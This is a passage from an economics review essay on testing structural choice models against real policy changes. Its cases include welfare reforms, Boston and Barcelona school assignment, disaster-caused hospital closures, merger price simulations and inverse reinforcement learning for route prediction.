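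To predict behavior in Texas, the model had to extrapolate women's responses beyond the range of benefits in the states used to estimate it. This is closer to what a government needs when it considers a large cut. A random holdout sample from the estimation states would not have tested this extrapolation, because the women in it would have faced the same range of benefits.

Todd and Wolpin report that the dynamic model's forecasts were plausible, and more plausible than those of a purely statistical model. This supports using economic theory to predict the effects of large changes, but "plausible" is a looser standard than a close match to a measured effect. The test also cannot separate the effect of low benefits from other differences between Texas and the other states. If Texan women had different tastes or job prospects, the accuracy of the forecasts might not show whether the model predicts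 responses to benefits correctly. Choi's forecasts for Vermont had the same weakness, but the Minnesota forecasts did not, because the treatment and control groups lived in the same places.

### Tax credits and childcare subsidies

Researchers can also study reforms to childcare subsidies and tax credits for low-paid workers, but several recent papers use such reforms to estimate models. *Welfare, Workfare and Labor Supply* (Agostinelli, Borghesan and Sorrenti, 2020) measures how single mothers responded to American tax-credit and welfare reforms in the 1990s, then uses those responses to estimate a structural model. *A structural meta-analysis of welfare reform experiments and their impacts on children* (Mullins, 2020) fits one model to the treatment and control groups of five welfare experiments at twelve sites. Chan and Liu estimated a model of mothers' work, childcare and fertility partly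 from a Norwegian reform that paid parents who did not use formal childcare.

This is a reasonable use of the evidence, but as with the Italian pension reforms, researchers cannot then test the models on the same data. With twelve sites, they could both estimate and test a model by leaving out one site at a time and predicting its results from the others.

Agostinelli and colleagues also identify a problem with the benchmarks. Economists often measure a reform's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. This method can mislead when the reform expands an existing program or when several programs change at once, as happened in the 1990s. A forecast that disagrees with such an estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

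The New Hope experiment in Milwaukee offered a random half of 1,357 low-income adults an earnings subsidy and help with childcare costs if they worked full time. According to Todd and Wolpin, Rodriguez estimated a dynamic model without using the measured differences between the treated and control groups, then compared the model's predictions with those differences. This was only a partial test because the estimation used data on treated families. Predicting their behavior from the control group alone would have been more demanding.

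Rodriguez used the model to separate the effects of the two subsidies, which the experiment had offered together. In the simulations, money restricted to childcare raised children's skills by 52 percent of a standard deviation, while the same amount in cash raised them by less than 1 percent. Rodriguez could not check this difference against the experiment, because no group received only one of the subsidies.

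### Whether dynamic models predict better

None of these studies tested a static and a dynamic model on the same reform, and their results do not clearly favor either kind. The static model failed in Minnesota and Vermont, and the dynamic search model failed in New Brunswick. Static models did reasonably well in Quebec, though the test there was weak, and in predicting school attendance in Mexico and Ecuador.

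The program's rules are a better guide to whether a researcher needs a static or a dynamic model. Canada's supplement had a 12-month deadline and a three-year limit, and a model in which people consider only this month's income cannot represent either. In the Vancouver experiment, new recipients changed their behavior up to a year before they could receive any payment. A static model would have predicted no such change.

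A dynamic model also requires assumptions about how people value the future, which are often hard to check. Lise and his colleagues could not estimate this separately from the cost of searching for work, so they borrowed a figure from an American study in which a dollar next year is worth 82 cents today. A static model avoids that assumption, and may predict almost as well when a change in benefits is permanent and people can claim them immediately. It may do worse if staying on welfare is easier than joining it, as may have been the case in Minnesota.

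## Predicting school applications after Boston changed families' options

Researchers tested the models of work and welfare after the reforms had happened. Pathak and Shi (2014) instead published their predictions for Boston in January 2014, in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, before the deadline for applying under the city's new system for assigning children to public schools. They later compared these predictions with what families did. To their knowledge, nobody since BART had published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them.

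Until 2013, Boston had three school zones. Families could rank any of the 25 to 30 elementary schools in their zone, along with schools within a mile of home and a few open to the whole city. The mayor wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to save on buses, and the city asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several plans. It chose one that Shi had designed. The plan gives each address its own list, mainly every school within a mile and the nearest schools in the better tiers. The district sets the tiers using test results. For a typical applicant to K1, the first of the two main kindergarten years, the plan added three schools, removed sixteen and kept nine. The change was about as large in K2, the year when school becomes compulsory.

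Forecasting was easier here than for BART because every school already existed, so the researchers could estimate a constant for each one instead of guessing it. Only about 7 percent of K1 families' first choices in 2014 were schools they could not have listed a year earlier. It was harder to predict where families would turn when the plan removed a school they liked, and about 16 percent of the previous year's K1 applicants would have lost their first choice. An ordinary logit model could predict these substitutions poorly because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

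### Why families had no reason to hide their preferences

Boston uses an assignment rule called deferred acceptance. Each child first applies to the school at the top of the family's list. A school with too many applicants gives priority to children who already attend, then to those with a sibling there, then to everyone else, and breaks ties by lottery number. It provisionally admits as many children as it has room for. The rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, which considers them alongside the children it has already admitted, some of whom may now lose their places. The process ends when no rejected child has another school left to apply to.

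Suppose a family likes a popular school best and a less popular one second. If it lists the popular school first and the child doesn't get in, the child competes for the second school on the same terms as if the family had listed that one first. So the family gains nothing by listing the schools in a different order from its true preferences, and the district told parents this in its school guide.

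Rankings are less informative about schools that families don't list. Many children enrolled in schools that their families could have listed but didn't. Pathak and Shi concluded from conversations with parents and staff that many families stopped listing schools once they felt sure of a place. They therefore did not assume that families disliked unlisted schools, and their simulations gave every family a list of up to ten schools.

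### Two preference models and a simple rule

The ordinary logit model has a constant for each school, which covers qualities such as reputation or safety. The measured characteristics include walking distance, whether the child or a sibling already attends, and whether the school has a program for English learners. Other terms let the weights on distance, test scores and a school's racial mix vary with the family's race and neighborhood income.

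A ranking contains more information than a single choice. The model treats it as a series of choices, in which the family picks its favorite school and then its favorite among those that remain. With V for the measured part of the value, the probability that a family ranks three schools in the order A, B, C is

P(A, B, C) = exp V(A) / [exp V(A) + exp V(B) + exp V(C)] × exp V(B) / [exp V(B) + exp V(C)]

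The 2013 data contained about 27,000 choices by 6,627 children. According to a simple version of the model fitted to the 2012 data, families would on average travel 5.4 extra miles for a school that a sibling attended.

Pathak and Shi also specified a mixed logit model, with varying weights on distance, test scores and some other characteristics. They could not finish estimating it before the deadline, so at first they published only the specification, then added the forecasts in a revision dated January 2015. So only the ordinary logit and simple-rule forecasts came before the applications.

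The simple rule requires no estimation. It assumes that children who already attend a school rank it first and that others start with a sibling's school. English learners then prefer programs designed for them. After that, every family prefers a better tier and, within a tier, the nearer school. School officials had used similar reasoning, and the district's new website displayed each school's tier. Pathak and Shi wrote in advance that if the rule predicted better than the estimated models, this would suggest that how the district presented the options mattered more than preferences estimated from past choices.

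### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 14 neighborhoods, Pathak and Shi forecast access to schools in the top two tiers, the average walking distance to the assigned school, and the number of children without a place after the main assignment round. Access here means the chance that a child would get into such a school if the family ranked all of them first. Pathak and Shi simulated a pool of applicants, drew rankings and lottery numbers for them, and ran the assignment rule, repeating this 1,000 times. They used the previous year's number of school places for both the forecasts and the "actual" outcomes, so the test excludes any error in predicting capacity.

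The table gives the typical error per neighborhood (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight). For the columns marked "actual applicants," the researchers reran the forecasts with the children who applied in 2014, still using preferences estimated before the reform.

| Outcome and model | K1, forecast applicants | K1, actual applicants | K2, forecast applicants | K2, actual applicants |
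|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, points: simple rule | 26 | 22 | 13 | 22 |
| Access, points: logit | 13 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Access, points: mixed logit | 13 | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Distance, miles: simple rule | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Distance, miles: logit | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Distance, miles: mixed logit | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Children without a place: simple rule | 30 | 8 | 34 | 15 |
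| Children without a place: logit | 22 | 7 | 41 | 14 |
| Children without a place: mixed logit | 21 | 7 | 40 | 15 |

With forecast applicants, both logit models were clearly more accurate than the simple rule in K1. In K2, the rule did slightly better on access and on children without a place, and about equally well on distance. This surprised Pathak and Shi, who had expected the logit models to do better throughout because of an earlier trial in which they predicted 2013 from data up to 2012. In that trial, the error for K2 access was 5 points with logit and 31 with the rule.

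The logit forecast ranges for K2 were also much too narrow. The 95 percent range for the number of children without a place contained the actual number in only 2 of the 14 neighborhoods.

### Errors in predicting who would apply

The largest errors came from the forecast of applicants, which extrapolated from the previous four years. It predicted that 1,482 children already in the school system would apply for K2, with a standard error of 30, but 2,051 applied, 19 standard errors more than predicted. It also predicted 2,196 new K2 applicants, but only 1,875 applied. English learners made up 15 percent of K2 applicants instead of the predicted 31 percent.

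Pathak and Shi think they might have foreseen the error for children already in the system, because it came from misunderstanding how the district changes program codes when children move up a grade. The number of new applicants fell after years of growth. The share of English learners fell because another office had changed the language test, which even the officials working with the researchers had not expected.

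When the actual applicants replaced the forecast ones, logit predicted every outcome in both grades more accurately than the simple rule, though only narrowly for children without a place. The rule's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22 points, so its earlier success depended on errors that canceled out. The rule exaggerated competition for the best schools because it predicted that more than half of families would rank a top-tier school first, when fewer than 35 percent did. The applicant forecast had too few K2 children in total, which probably made competition look weaker than it was.

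Another check combined families' actual rankings with the forecast number of applicants. In K1, the error for children without a place was 22, the same as in the original logit forecast, so even perfect knowledge of how families rank schools would not have improved that prediction. In K2, the error fell from 41 to 15, but the check also used the actual mix of applicants, including the correct share of English learners.

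### Whether preferences stayed the same

Pathak and Shi then estimated the logit models again from the 2014 rankings. The new estimates did not predict the outcomes much better, as they should have if the reform had changed how families valued schools. Logit's error for access was 7 points in K1 and 13 in K2, slightly worse than with the old estimates, and the other errors barely changed. The share of first choices that logit predicted wrongly fell from 54 to 49 percent in K1 and from 32 to 31 percent in K2. Even this small gain overstates the improvement, because the new estimates were tested on the same data used to produce them.

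However, the weights did change, and some of the changes were statistically significant. For a white or Asian family in a neighborhood with a median income of $50,000, the estimated dislike of each extra mile rose by about 26 percent, compared with about 9 percent for a Black or Hispanic family in the same neighborhood. The weight on programs for English learners fell by more than half, but this may not reflect a change in taste, because the new language test had changed which children counted as learners. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that preferences changed too little to affect these particular forecasts.

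The assumption about list length mattered more for access. When the researchers also used the actual number of schools each family listed, logit's error fell to 3 points in K1 and 7 in K2. They did not consider list length a major source of error overall, because it made little difference to distance.

### Whether errors in the inputs count against the model

Pathak and Shi anticipate the objection that economic models predict a policy's effects when everything else stays the same, so forecast errors caused by a change in the language test shouldn't count against them. They reply that comparing forecasts with actual outcomes provides the only objective evidence of how useful the forecasts are for policy decisions.

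Which view is right depends on what the forecast is for. A district deciding how many classrooms to open needs to know how many children will have no place, and the logit forecast of that number for K2 was less accurate than a simple rule. The rerun with actual applicants is the better test for a researcher who wants to know whether estimated preferences still hold when families' options change, and the logit models did well on it. The researchers could do the rerun only after they had the new data, but they used the old estimates, so they had little room to tune it.

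The rerun also does not fully separate errors in the estimated preferences from errors in the inputs. New applications may have fallen because there were fewer young children in Boston, or because more families chose charter or private schools. In the second case, part of the error came from family choices the model left out. Pathak and Shi had no data that could separate these explanations.

The abstract of the paper's 2017 draft concludes that the models are "indeed 'structural'" and can predict well if the inputs are accurate. The 2018 draft keeps the finding about stable preferences but calls accurate prediction of a reform's outcome "an elusive goal." The later wording fits the results better, since forecasters can't know in advance who will apply.

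### Whether Boston would have chosen a different plan

A forecast with large errors can still identify the best plan if it is wrong about every plan in the same way. To check whether this happened, Pathak and Shi compared eight plans, including the old zones, two at a time on each outcome in each neighborhood. Nobody could observe the results of plans that Boston did not adopt, so they judged the forecasts against logit estimates from 2014, with the 2014 applicants.

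Results based on preferences estimated before the reform differed from the standard on which plan looked better in 5 percent of comparisons. This rose to 16 percent when the previous year's applicants were used as well. The simple rule, also with the previous year's applicants, differed from the standard in 32 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This test favors logit because the standard is a logit model.

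Some of the reversals were large. For K1 children in the Allston-Brighton neighborhood, the pre-reform model predicted 96 percent access under the plan Boston chose, higher than under any rival except a ten-zone plan and a variant of the chosen plan. With 2014 preferences and applicants, the figure was 78 percent, lower than under any other plan except the old zones. Pathak and Shi conclude that the city might have picked another plan if it had known who would apply. That is possible but far from certain, because the decision was a compromise among many neighborhoods and several goals.

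### Barcelona, where honesty could cost a family its place

The Boston test relied on families ranking schools honestly. *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, 2020) tested a model in Barcelona, where families had good reason not to rank schools honestly. Barcelona used the rule that Boston had abandoned in 2005, under which each school fills its places with children who listed it first and considers others only if places remain. These admissions are final, so a family rejected by its first choice may find its second choice already full.

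Suppose a family values a popular school at 100, a nearby school at 80 and any school with seats left over at 20. It has a 30 percent chance at the popular school if it lists that school first. The nearby school will certainly admit the child if listed first, but will otherwise be full. Listing the popular school first is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, and listing the nearby school first is worth 80, so the family should list the nearby school first. A model that assumes families list schools in their true order of preference would wrongly infer that the family prefers the nearby school. If the city then redraws its zones and the family's chance at the popular school rises to 90 percent, listing that school first is worth 92. The family changes its list although its preferences are the same.

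The Barcelona model handles this by separating the value v(j) of school j from the chance p(r, j) of getting in when it is in position r on the list. Leaving out some details, a strategic family works backward from the end of its list:

W(r) = maxⱼ { p(r, j) · v(j) + [1 − p(r, j)] · W(r + 1) }

Here W(r) is the value of reaching position r without a place. The model also allows for families who simply list their true favorites, but an estimated 96 percent of families were strategic. Consistent with this estimate, about 41 percent of families could have listed a school that was better, cheaper and closer than their first choice, but on average they had a higher chance of admission at only 14 percent of such schools.

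Calsamiglia and colleagues estimated the model on 6,836 families who applied in 2006 and tested it on 2007, when the city abruptly redrew the zones that gave families priority. The share of families whose first choice was in their zone only under the old boundaries fell from 24.1 to 12.0 percent, and the model predicted 14.6 percent. The share whose first choice was in their zone only under the new boundaries rose from 3.0 to 12.0 percent, and the model predicted 10.9 percent. A forecast of no change would have missed these shares by 12 and 9 percentage points. It would have predicted the average quality and distance of first choices about as well as the model did, because those averages hardly changed.

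This was an easier test than Boston's original forecast. The researchers did not publish predictions in advance. They used the actual 2007 applicants and calculated each school's admission chances from the 2007 applications. A forecast made beforehand would have had to predict both the applicants and the admission chances, which depend on the schools every other family lists. The test is closer to Boston's rerun with actual applicants, and like that rerun, it suggests that estimated preferences can remain useful after families' circumstances change.

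Calsamiglia and colleagues also used the model to estimate that switching to deferred acceptance would make the average Barcelona family worse off by the equivalent of €1,020. The 2007 reform changed the zones but kept the assignment rule, so it could not test whether families would start ranking schools honestly under a new rule.

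## Predicting where patients go when a hospital closes

Boston's plan removed some schools from families' lists but added others, and the mix of applicants changed in the same year. A disaster that destroys one hospital but not its neighbors comes closer to removing a single option and changing nothing else. *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) uses six such closures to test the models that regulators apply to hospital mergers.

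American hospitals negotiate their prices with insurers. An insurer can resist a high price from one hospital if most of its patients would readily go to another one nearby. If the two hospitals merge, an insurer that refuses their price may lose both, so the merged hospitals can charge more. Regulators therefore want to know the diversion ratio, the share of one hospital's patients who would go to a particular rival if the first became unavailable. Insurers rarely drop a hospital for reasons unrelated to patients' choices, so regulators usually calculate the ratio from a choice model. The US Federal Trade Commission, where all three researchers worked, has used such calculations in court.

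### Six closures and eight models

An earthquake closed St. John's Hospital in Santa Monica in 1994. Tornadoes destroyed Sumter Regional Hospital in rural Georgia in 2007 and Moore Medical Center, near Oklahoma City, in 2013. Superstorm Sandy closed the NYU Langone, Bellevue and Coney Island hospitals in New York in 2012.

State records listed every hospital stay of at least 24 hours, with the patient's zip code, age, sex and diagnosis. For each closed hospital, the researchers estimated the models on stays from before the disaster by patients in the area that had supplied about 90 percent of its admissions. Sumter had treated half of all patients in its area, and the other closed hospitals had each treated between 9 and 18 percent in theirs.

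All eight models were forms of logit. If P(i, j) is the probability that patient i chooses hospital j, the probability that the patient goes to hospital k once j has closed is

D(i, k) = P(i, k) / [1 − P(i, j)]

If a patient had a 40 percent chance of using the closed hospital and a 30 percent chance of using hospital k, the closure would raise the patient's chance of using k to 50 percent. This follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies here only to each patient individually. The predicted diversion ratio is the average of D(i, k) across patients, with more weight on those who were more likely to use the closed hospital.

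The observed ratio comes from market shares:

observed diversion to k = (k's share after − k's share before) / j's share before

If a hospital that closes had 20 percent of patients and a rival's share rises from 10 to 15 percent, the rival has taken a quarter of the closed hospital's patients.

### How accurate the models were

The six closures gave 94 diversion ratios. For each model, Raval and his colleagues fitted a line relating the prediction error to the observed ratio. A perfect model would have a slope of zero, and a forecast that divided patients equally among the remaining hospitals would have a slope close to −1. The table gives approximate results for urgent admissions and births, which patients can't easily postpone.

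| What the model uses | Number of models | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Overall market shares only | 1 | −0.6 |
| Travel time and recorded hospital characteristics | 2 | −0.6 |
| Patients' location and a separate constant or share for each hospital | 5 | −0.4 |

Every model predicted too little diversion to the hospitals that gained the most patients. For example, when a hospital took 20 percent of the closed hospital's patients, one of the better models predicted about 15 percent on average, counting all admissions.

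Information on where patients lived improved the forecasts, as did a constant for each hospital, but further detail about patients did not. A model with only travel time and hospital constants predicted diversion about as well as one that sorted patients into narrow groups by zip code, severity, age and diagnosis, although the detailed model was much better at predicting individual choices.

The slope can exaggerate the bias. Some hospitals gain many patients for reasons that no forecast could include, and those hospitals are more likely to have large observed ratios. Even a forecast that isn't too low on average would look too low for hospitals with large ratios. Sorting hospitals by distance avoids this problem, because distance doesn't depend on the outcome. The narrow-group model underpredicted diversion to closer-than-average hospitals by 1.2 percentage points per hospital. It overpredicted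 diversion by 7.4 points for the small or distant hospitals that the researchers combined into one option.

One explanation is that people who had used the closed hospital disliked traveling more than their neighbors did, in ways the records did not show. To test this, Raval and colleagues let the weight on travel time vary at random across patients, as in mixed logit. The slope shrank by 20 to 25 percent, but most of the error remained. In one version, they chose the amount of variation for each closure using only the other closures, so they did not tune it to the result being predicted. This safeguard was weaker in New York, where the hospitals' service areas overlapped and all three closed in the same storm.

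Loyalty may also contribute. *Patient Loyalty in Hospital Choice* (Irace, 2018) used emergency admissions and the Sandy closures to show that trying a hospital makes patients more likely to return to it. Some patients who traveled far before a disaster may have been returning to a familiar hospital, whereas patients who had just lost their usual one had less reason to make the trip. Irace's finding also means that a closure can change later preferences, so diversion over several years could differ from diversion in the first two months, the only period the New York test covered.

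### Whether the disasters changed more than patients' options

A storm or earthquake can also block roads, damage homes and change who needs a hospital. Raval and his colleagues left out the month of each disaster and, in Santa Monica, the months before the damaged freeway reopened. They then checked several other explanations for the models' errors:

- **Damaged homes.** Removing the worst-hit zip codes around three of the hospitals made the narrow-group model's slope worse, at −0.46 instead of −0.37.
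- **A different mix of patients.** Urgent admissions fell by 3 to 11 percent in five of the six areas. Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics barely changed the slope, which went from −0.43 to −0.41.
- **Full hospitals.** Five New York hospitals became crowded after the storm. If crowding had turned patients away, the models should have predicted too many patients there, but they predicted too few at three and about the right number at two.

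Changes in where doctors worked are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the prediction errors. Lenox Hill Hospital welcomed doctors from NYU, and 45 percent of the patients admitted by NYU's regular doctors after the storm went there. The narrow-group model predicted that Lenox Hill would take 7 percent of the closed hospitals' patients in NYU's area, but the hospital took 20 percent. Many other doctors stopped admitting patients. For example, admissions by Coney Island's regular doctors fell by almost 94 percent, so their patients may have had to find a new doctor as well as a new hospital.

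If an insurer dropped NYU, NYU's doctors would have less reason to move to Lenox Hill than they did when NYU closed, because they could still treat other insurers' patients at NYU. The Lenox Hill error is therefore weak evidence against using the model to assess a merger. An insurer's customers could also switch insurers to keep their hospital, which nobody could do when a tornado closed the hospital.

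Doctors' referrals can cause prediction errors even when no doctor moves. In an example from the study, the closed hospital had half of all patients, hospital A had 15 percent and hospital B had 35 percent. A model based on these shares sends 30 percent of the displaced patients to A and 70 percent to B. But if the doctors who sent most patients to the closed hospital never refer anyone to A, the correct split could be 20 percent to A and 80 percent to B. The records usually don't identify the referring doctor, so the model can't account for this.

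### Machine learning after a closure

Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, used the same closures to compare logit with methods that rely less on economic theory to find patterns in the data. The best of these methods, which averaged the predictions of thousands of decision trees, correctly predicted 46 percent of patients' choices after the disasters, compared with 40 percent for logit and 29 percent for a rule that assigned every patient to the most popular hospital.

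The tree methods' advantage over logit was smaller for the patients whom the closures affected most. Among patients with less than a 10 percent chance of having used the closed hospital, they made 24 percent more correct predictions than logit. Among those with more than a 30 percent chance, they made 12 percent more. Around Sumter, every machine-learning method did worse than logit for patients with at least a 50 percent chance of using the closed hospital.

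The methods ranked in nearly the same order on a random holdout sample from before the disasters as they did afterward, but the holdout test understated logit's value. When the researchers combined all the forecasts to best match that sample, logit received 2 percent of the weight. For the most affected patients after the disasters, it received 18 percent in the best combination. Raval and colleagues attribute the difference to logit's assumption that people care about travel time. The other methods relied on past choices in each zip code without that assumption, so they had less useful information once patients had to choose differently.

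### Removing snacks from vending machines

An experiment can remove an option without damaging anything else. In *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2018) worked with the Mark Vend Company to study what customers bought when vending machines stopped stocking particular snacks. An earlier version of the study describes removing six top-selling products, one or two at a time. The researchers measured diversion both directly from sales and with an estimated demand model. Although the removals were random, total sales vary from week to week, so for the direct measure they also had to separate the effect of a removal from changes in overall demand.

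Both methods found that many customers switched to the remaining snacks. The amount of switching differed between manufacturers, and in some cases it was high enough for a merger to warrant closer scrutiny. Regulators often assess this with an index that, for two products at the same price, multiplies the diversion ratio by the rival product's profit margin. With a 50 percent margin, a diversion ratio of 20 percent gives an index of 10 percent. If a model predicted a diversion ratio of 15 percent instead, the index would be 7.5 percent and the merger would look less harmful.

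Buyers may switch to different products when a snack is removed than when its price rises slightly. Suppose 80 of a chocolate bar's 100 buyers would replace it with other chocolate, and the other 20 watch prices closely and would switch to crackers. Removing the bar sends 20 percent of its buyers to crackers. If the price rises by a few cents, nearly everyone who leaves may be price-conscious, so the diversion ratio for crackers could be close to 100 percent. An ordinary logit model without differences in taste gives the same ratio in both cases. Conlon and Mortimer (2019) note that regulators may need either measure, depending on whether they expect small price rises or discontinued products. The removal measure is the relevant one for hospitals because most insured patients don't pay the difference in price between them.

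### Predicting prices after a merger

A merger simulation goes further and predicts new prices. It combines estimated demand with an assumption about how firms behave, usually that each firm sets the prices that maximize its own profit, given its rivals' prices. For each product j, this means

q(j) + Σₖ [p(k) − c(k)] · ∂q(k)/∂p(j) = 0

where q is sales, p is price, c is the cost of one more unit, and the sum covers all the products the firm owns. The researcher first uses current prices and estimated demand to solve for the costs. Adding the other company's products to the sum represents the merger. A price rise on one product now sends some customers to another product the firm owns, so it loses less by raising the price.

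A wrong forecast can come from the demand model, the assumed behavior of firms, or the costs. Balan and Brand found that three methods for simulating hospital mergers worked reasonably well on artificial data, but artificial data can't show whether real hospitals behave as the theory assumes.

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulations of five American airline mergers from the 1980s with the fares that followed, and found that standard methods were not generally accurate. To find out why, Peters added post-merger information to the model in stages. A 2003 version of the paper covered six mergers and found that the change in ownership could explain a large part of the price changes. Shifts in demand and the entry of new competitors explained little of the rest, which left changes in costs or in how airlines competed as possible explanations. The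 2006 article concludes that airlines' departures from the behavior the model assumed played an important role. This evidence is indirect because Peters inferred the role of behavior and costs from what the measured factors left unexplained.

Airlines can also change their service. In the model in *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (Li, Mazur and colleagues, 2022), airlines choose between nonstop and connecting flights before setting fares. The model matched what had happened after past mergers, but the researchers already knew those outcomes, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast.

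### A forecast for Swedish painkillers

A Swedish case offers a forecast made before the merger. In 2009 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought AstraZeneca Tika (AZT), the only other company selling paracetamol in Sweden. During the investigation, Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven simulated the merger for the competition authority. They later compared the results with two years of actual prices, as Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) report in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*

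They used a nested logit model that grouped painkillers by form and active ingredient. In one version, a product's value fell in proportion to its price, which makes buyers of expensive products much more sensitive to percentage price changes. In the other, it fell with the logarithm of price. The table gives the predicted average rise in paracetamol prices, in percent. "Partial coordination" means firms give their rivals' profits 75 percent of the weight they give their own.

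| Demand model | Cost savings | Independent pricing | Partial coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | None | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| Logarithm of price | 25% | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| Price itself | None | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Price itself | 25% | 1.6 | 9.0 |

The actual rise was 42 percent, or 35 percent relative to competing painkillers. The closest forecast was 34 percent. It came from the demand model that the researchers had preferred during the investigation because it implied profit margins closer to the companies' own cost figures. In this case, the form of the demand model mattered more for the average price than the assumed behavior did. Without cost savings, switching to the other demand model lowered the forecast by 12 to 21 percentage points, while changing the assumed behavior moved it by 3 to 6.

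The authority approved the merger anyway, partly because it expected the deregulation of pharmacies to bring in new competitors, but few arrived.

The average hides larger errors. This table compares the preferred forecast, with independent pricing and no cost savings, with what happened.

| | Price, predicted | Price, actual | Market share, predicted | Market share, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
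| AZT | +21% | +43% | −3.4 points | −5.6 points |
| GSK | +60% | +46% | −3.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Ibuprofen | +0.7% | +0.1% | +3.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Aspirin | +0.8% | +11% | +3.3 points | −1.6 points |

Some of these errors probably came from the supply side. Partial coordination raises the predicted price increase for aspirin only to 3 percent, so it can't explain the whole 11 percent. Regulators had also made aspirin and paracetamol producers sell smaller packages, which may have raised their costs. The published version of the study (2016) considers both a cost increase and partial collusion. The price error partly caused the error in aspirin's market share, since buyers had less reason to switch to aspirin once it cost more.

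Different pricing assumptions can't explain GSK's market share. GSK and AZT raised their prices by similar percentages, so the demand model implies they should have lost similar proportions of their sales. Instead, AZT lost about a sixth of its share and GSK almost none. Björnerstedt and Verboven suggest that GSK may have favored its own brands after taking over AZT. If so, the estimated preferences could have been right before the merger and wrong afterward.

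Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, studied 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods and found that simulations usually predicted larger price changes than the ones that occurred. The Swedish simulation erred in the other direction for the merging firms. One possible reason for the overprediction is that the sample includes only completed mergers, and regulators may be more likely to allow mergers that they expect to cut costs. Full simulations still identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler approximations or rules based on market structure did.

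## Predicting routes on road and transit networks that have changed

A driver whose usual bridge has closed makes a series of choices, whereas a patient whose hospital has closed makes one choice among the hospitals that remain. The bridge closure can change the driver's best turn several miles before the bridge. Even a small road network contains too many routes to list, so machine-learning researchers often treat a trip as a sequence of turns and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer which roads drivers prefer.

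### Learning the cost of roads instead of copying turns

In an IRL route model, the driver's situation is the stretch of road the car is on, called a link, and each action is a turn onto another link. Every link has a reward, usually negative, that depends on features such as its length, speed limit and road type. The trip ends at the destination. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the recursion that IRL shares with dynamic discrete choice models, and show that without discounting the probability of a whole route is

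P(route) = exp[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) − W(start)]

Here r(1) to r(n) are the rewards of the links on the route. W(start) is the log of a sum over every possible route to the destination, where each route contributes the exponential of its total reward. To forecast behavior on a changed map, a researcher keeps the rule that assigns rewards to links, adds or removes links, and solves for W again. A planner could represent a new cycle lane by changing one feature of a street.

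The main alternative to IRL is behavior cloning, which learns the probability of each turn directly from past trips. Suppose each minute of driving lowers the reward by 0.3. At one junction, turning left leads over a bridge and takes 10 minutes, while turning right leads through a tunnel and takes 14. The IRL model predicts that 77 percent of drivers turn left. The city then closes the bridge, so anyone who turns left has to double back and spends 24 minutes. If drivers know about the closure, the model predicts, when solved again, that 5 percent turn left.

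A model that had only copied turns would still send 77 percent left, toward the closed bridge, where past trips contain no example of turning around. Tran and colleagues note that such errors build up, because one wrong turn leads to a place the model's data do not cover, where its next prediction is more likely to be wrong too.

The best turn also depends on where the driver is going. A simple cloned model therefore needs separate turn probabilities for every combination of location and destination, while a reward-based model can use one set of link rewards for all destinations. The two approaches can be more alike in practice, because a researcher can give a cloned model the remaining distance to the destination and recalculate it whenever the map changes.

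### More trips on the same map

The easiest test is predicting new trips on an unchanged network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a very large test of this kind, in which Google's researchers trained on trips from some dates in a two-week period and tested on trips from the others. Worldwide, their IRL model's top-ranked route exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6 percent of car trips. The fastest route matched on 38.9 percent, and the fastest route with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched on 42.8 percent.

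Much of the gain came from learning about individual roads. The model had about 360 million parameters, and nearly all of them were corrections to the rewards of individual links. In nine development cities, a neural network based on road features raised exact matches from 42.7 to 46.3 percent, and adding the link corrections raised them to 50.3 percent. One correction fixed an error in Nottingham, where the map marked a useful road as private because of a gate that never closes.

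These corrections improve predictions for existing roads, but nobody can estimate one for a road that has not opened. The Google models also learned local preferences, since a model trained on one region did worse in others.

### New destinations and a simulated closure

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, tested models on a harder task, predicting trips to destinations absent from training. They used 24,470 taxi trips on a 712-link network in Shanghai. IRL predicted these trips better than cloning and two kinds of logit model. Learning rewards helped most when data were scarce. Cloning did much worse than the other models with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but was about as accurate as IRL with 10,000.

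The comparison with logit is less informative. One of the logit models could predict only the five shortest routes, but taxi drivers used 12 routes between one pair of places that Zhao and Liang show as an example. The IRL model also relied heavily on data about the remaining distance and number of turns to the destination. Without that data, its predicted routes often went in circles.

Zhao and Liang then deleted a link from the map and had each model predict new routes between one pair of places. The IRL model's detours looked sensible, but the link was still open in reality, so there was no behavior to compare them with. The model found these detours using updated distances and the turn probabilities it had learned alongside its rewards, rather than by solving the routing problem again from those rewards. A cloned model given the same distances could find a detour in the same way, so the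 example doesn't show that learning rewards helps when a road closes.

Researchers can also test a method on simulated travelers with known preferences by altering the network, as Tran and colleagues suggest. But this can't show whether real travelers' preferences stay the same when a network changes, because the researcher keeps the simulated travelers' preferences fixed.

### A new metro line in Amsterdam

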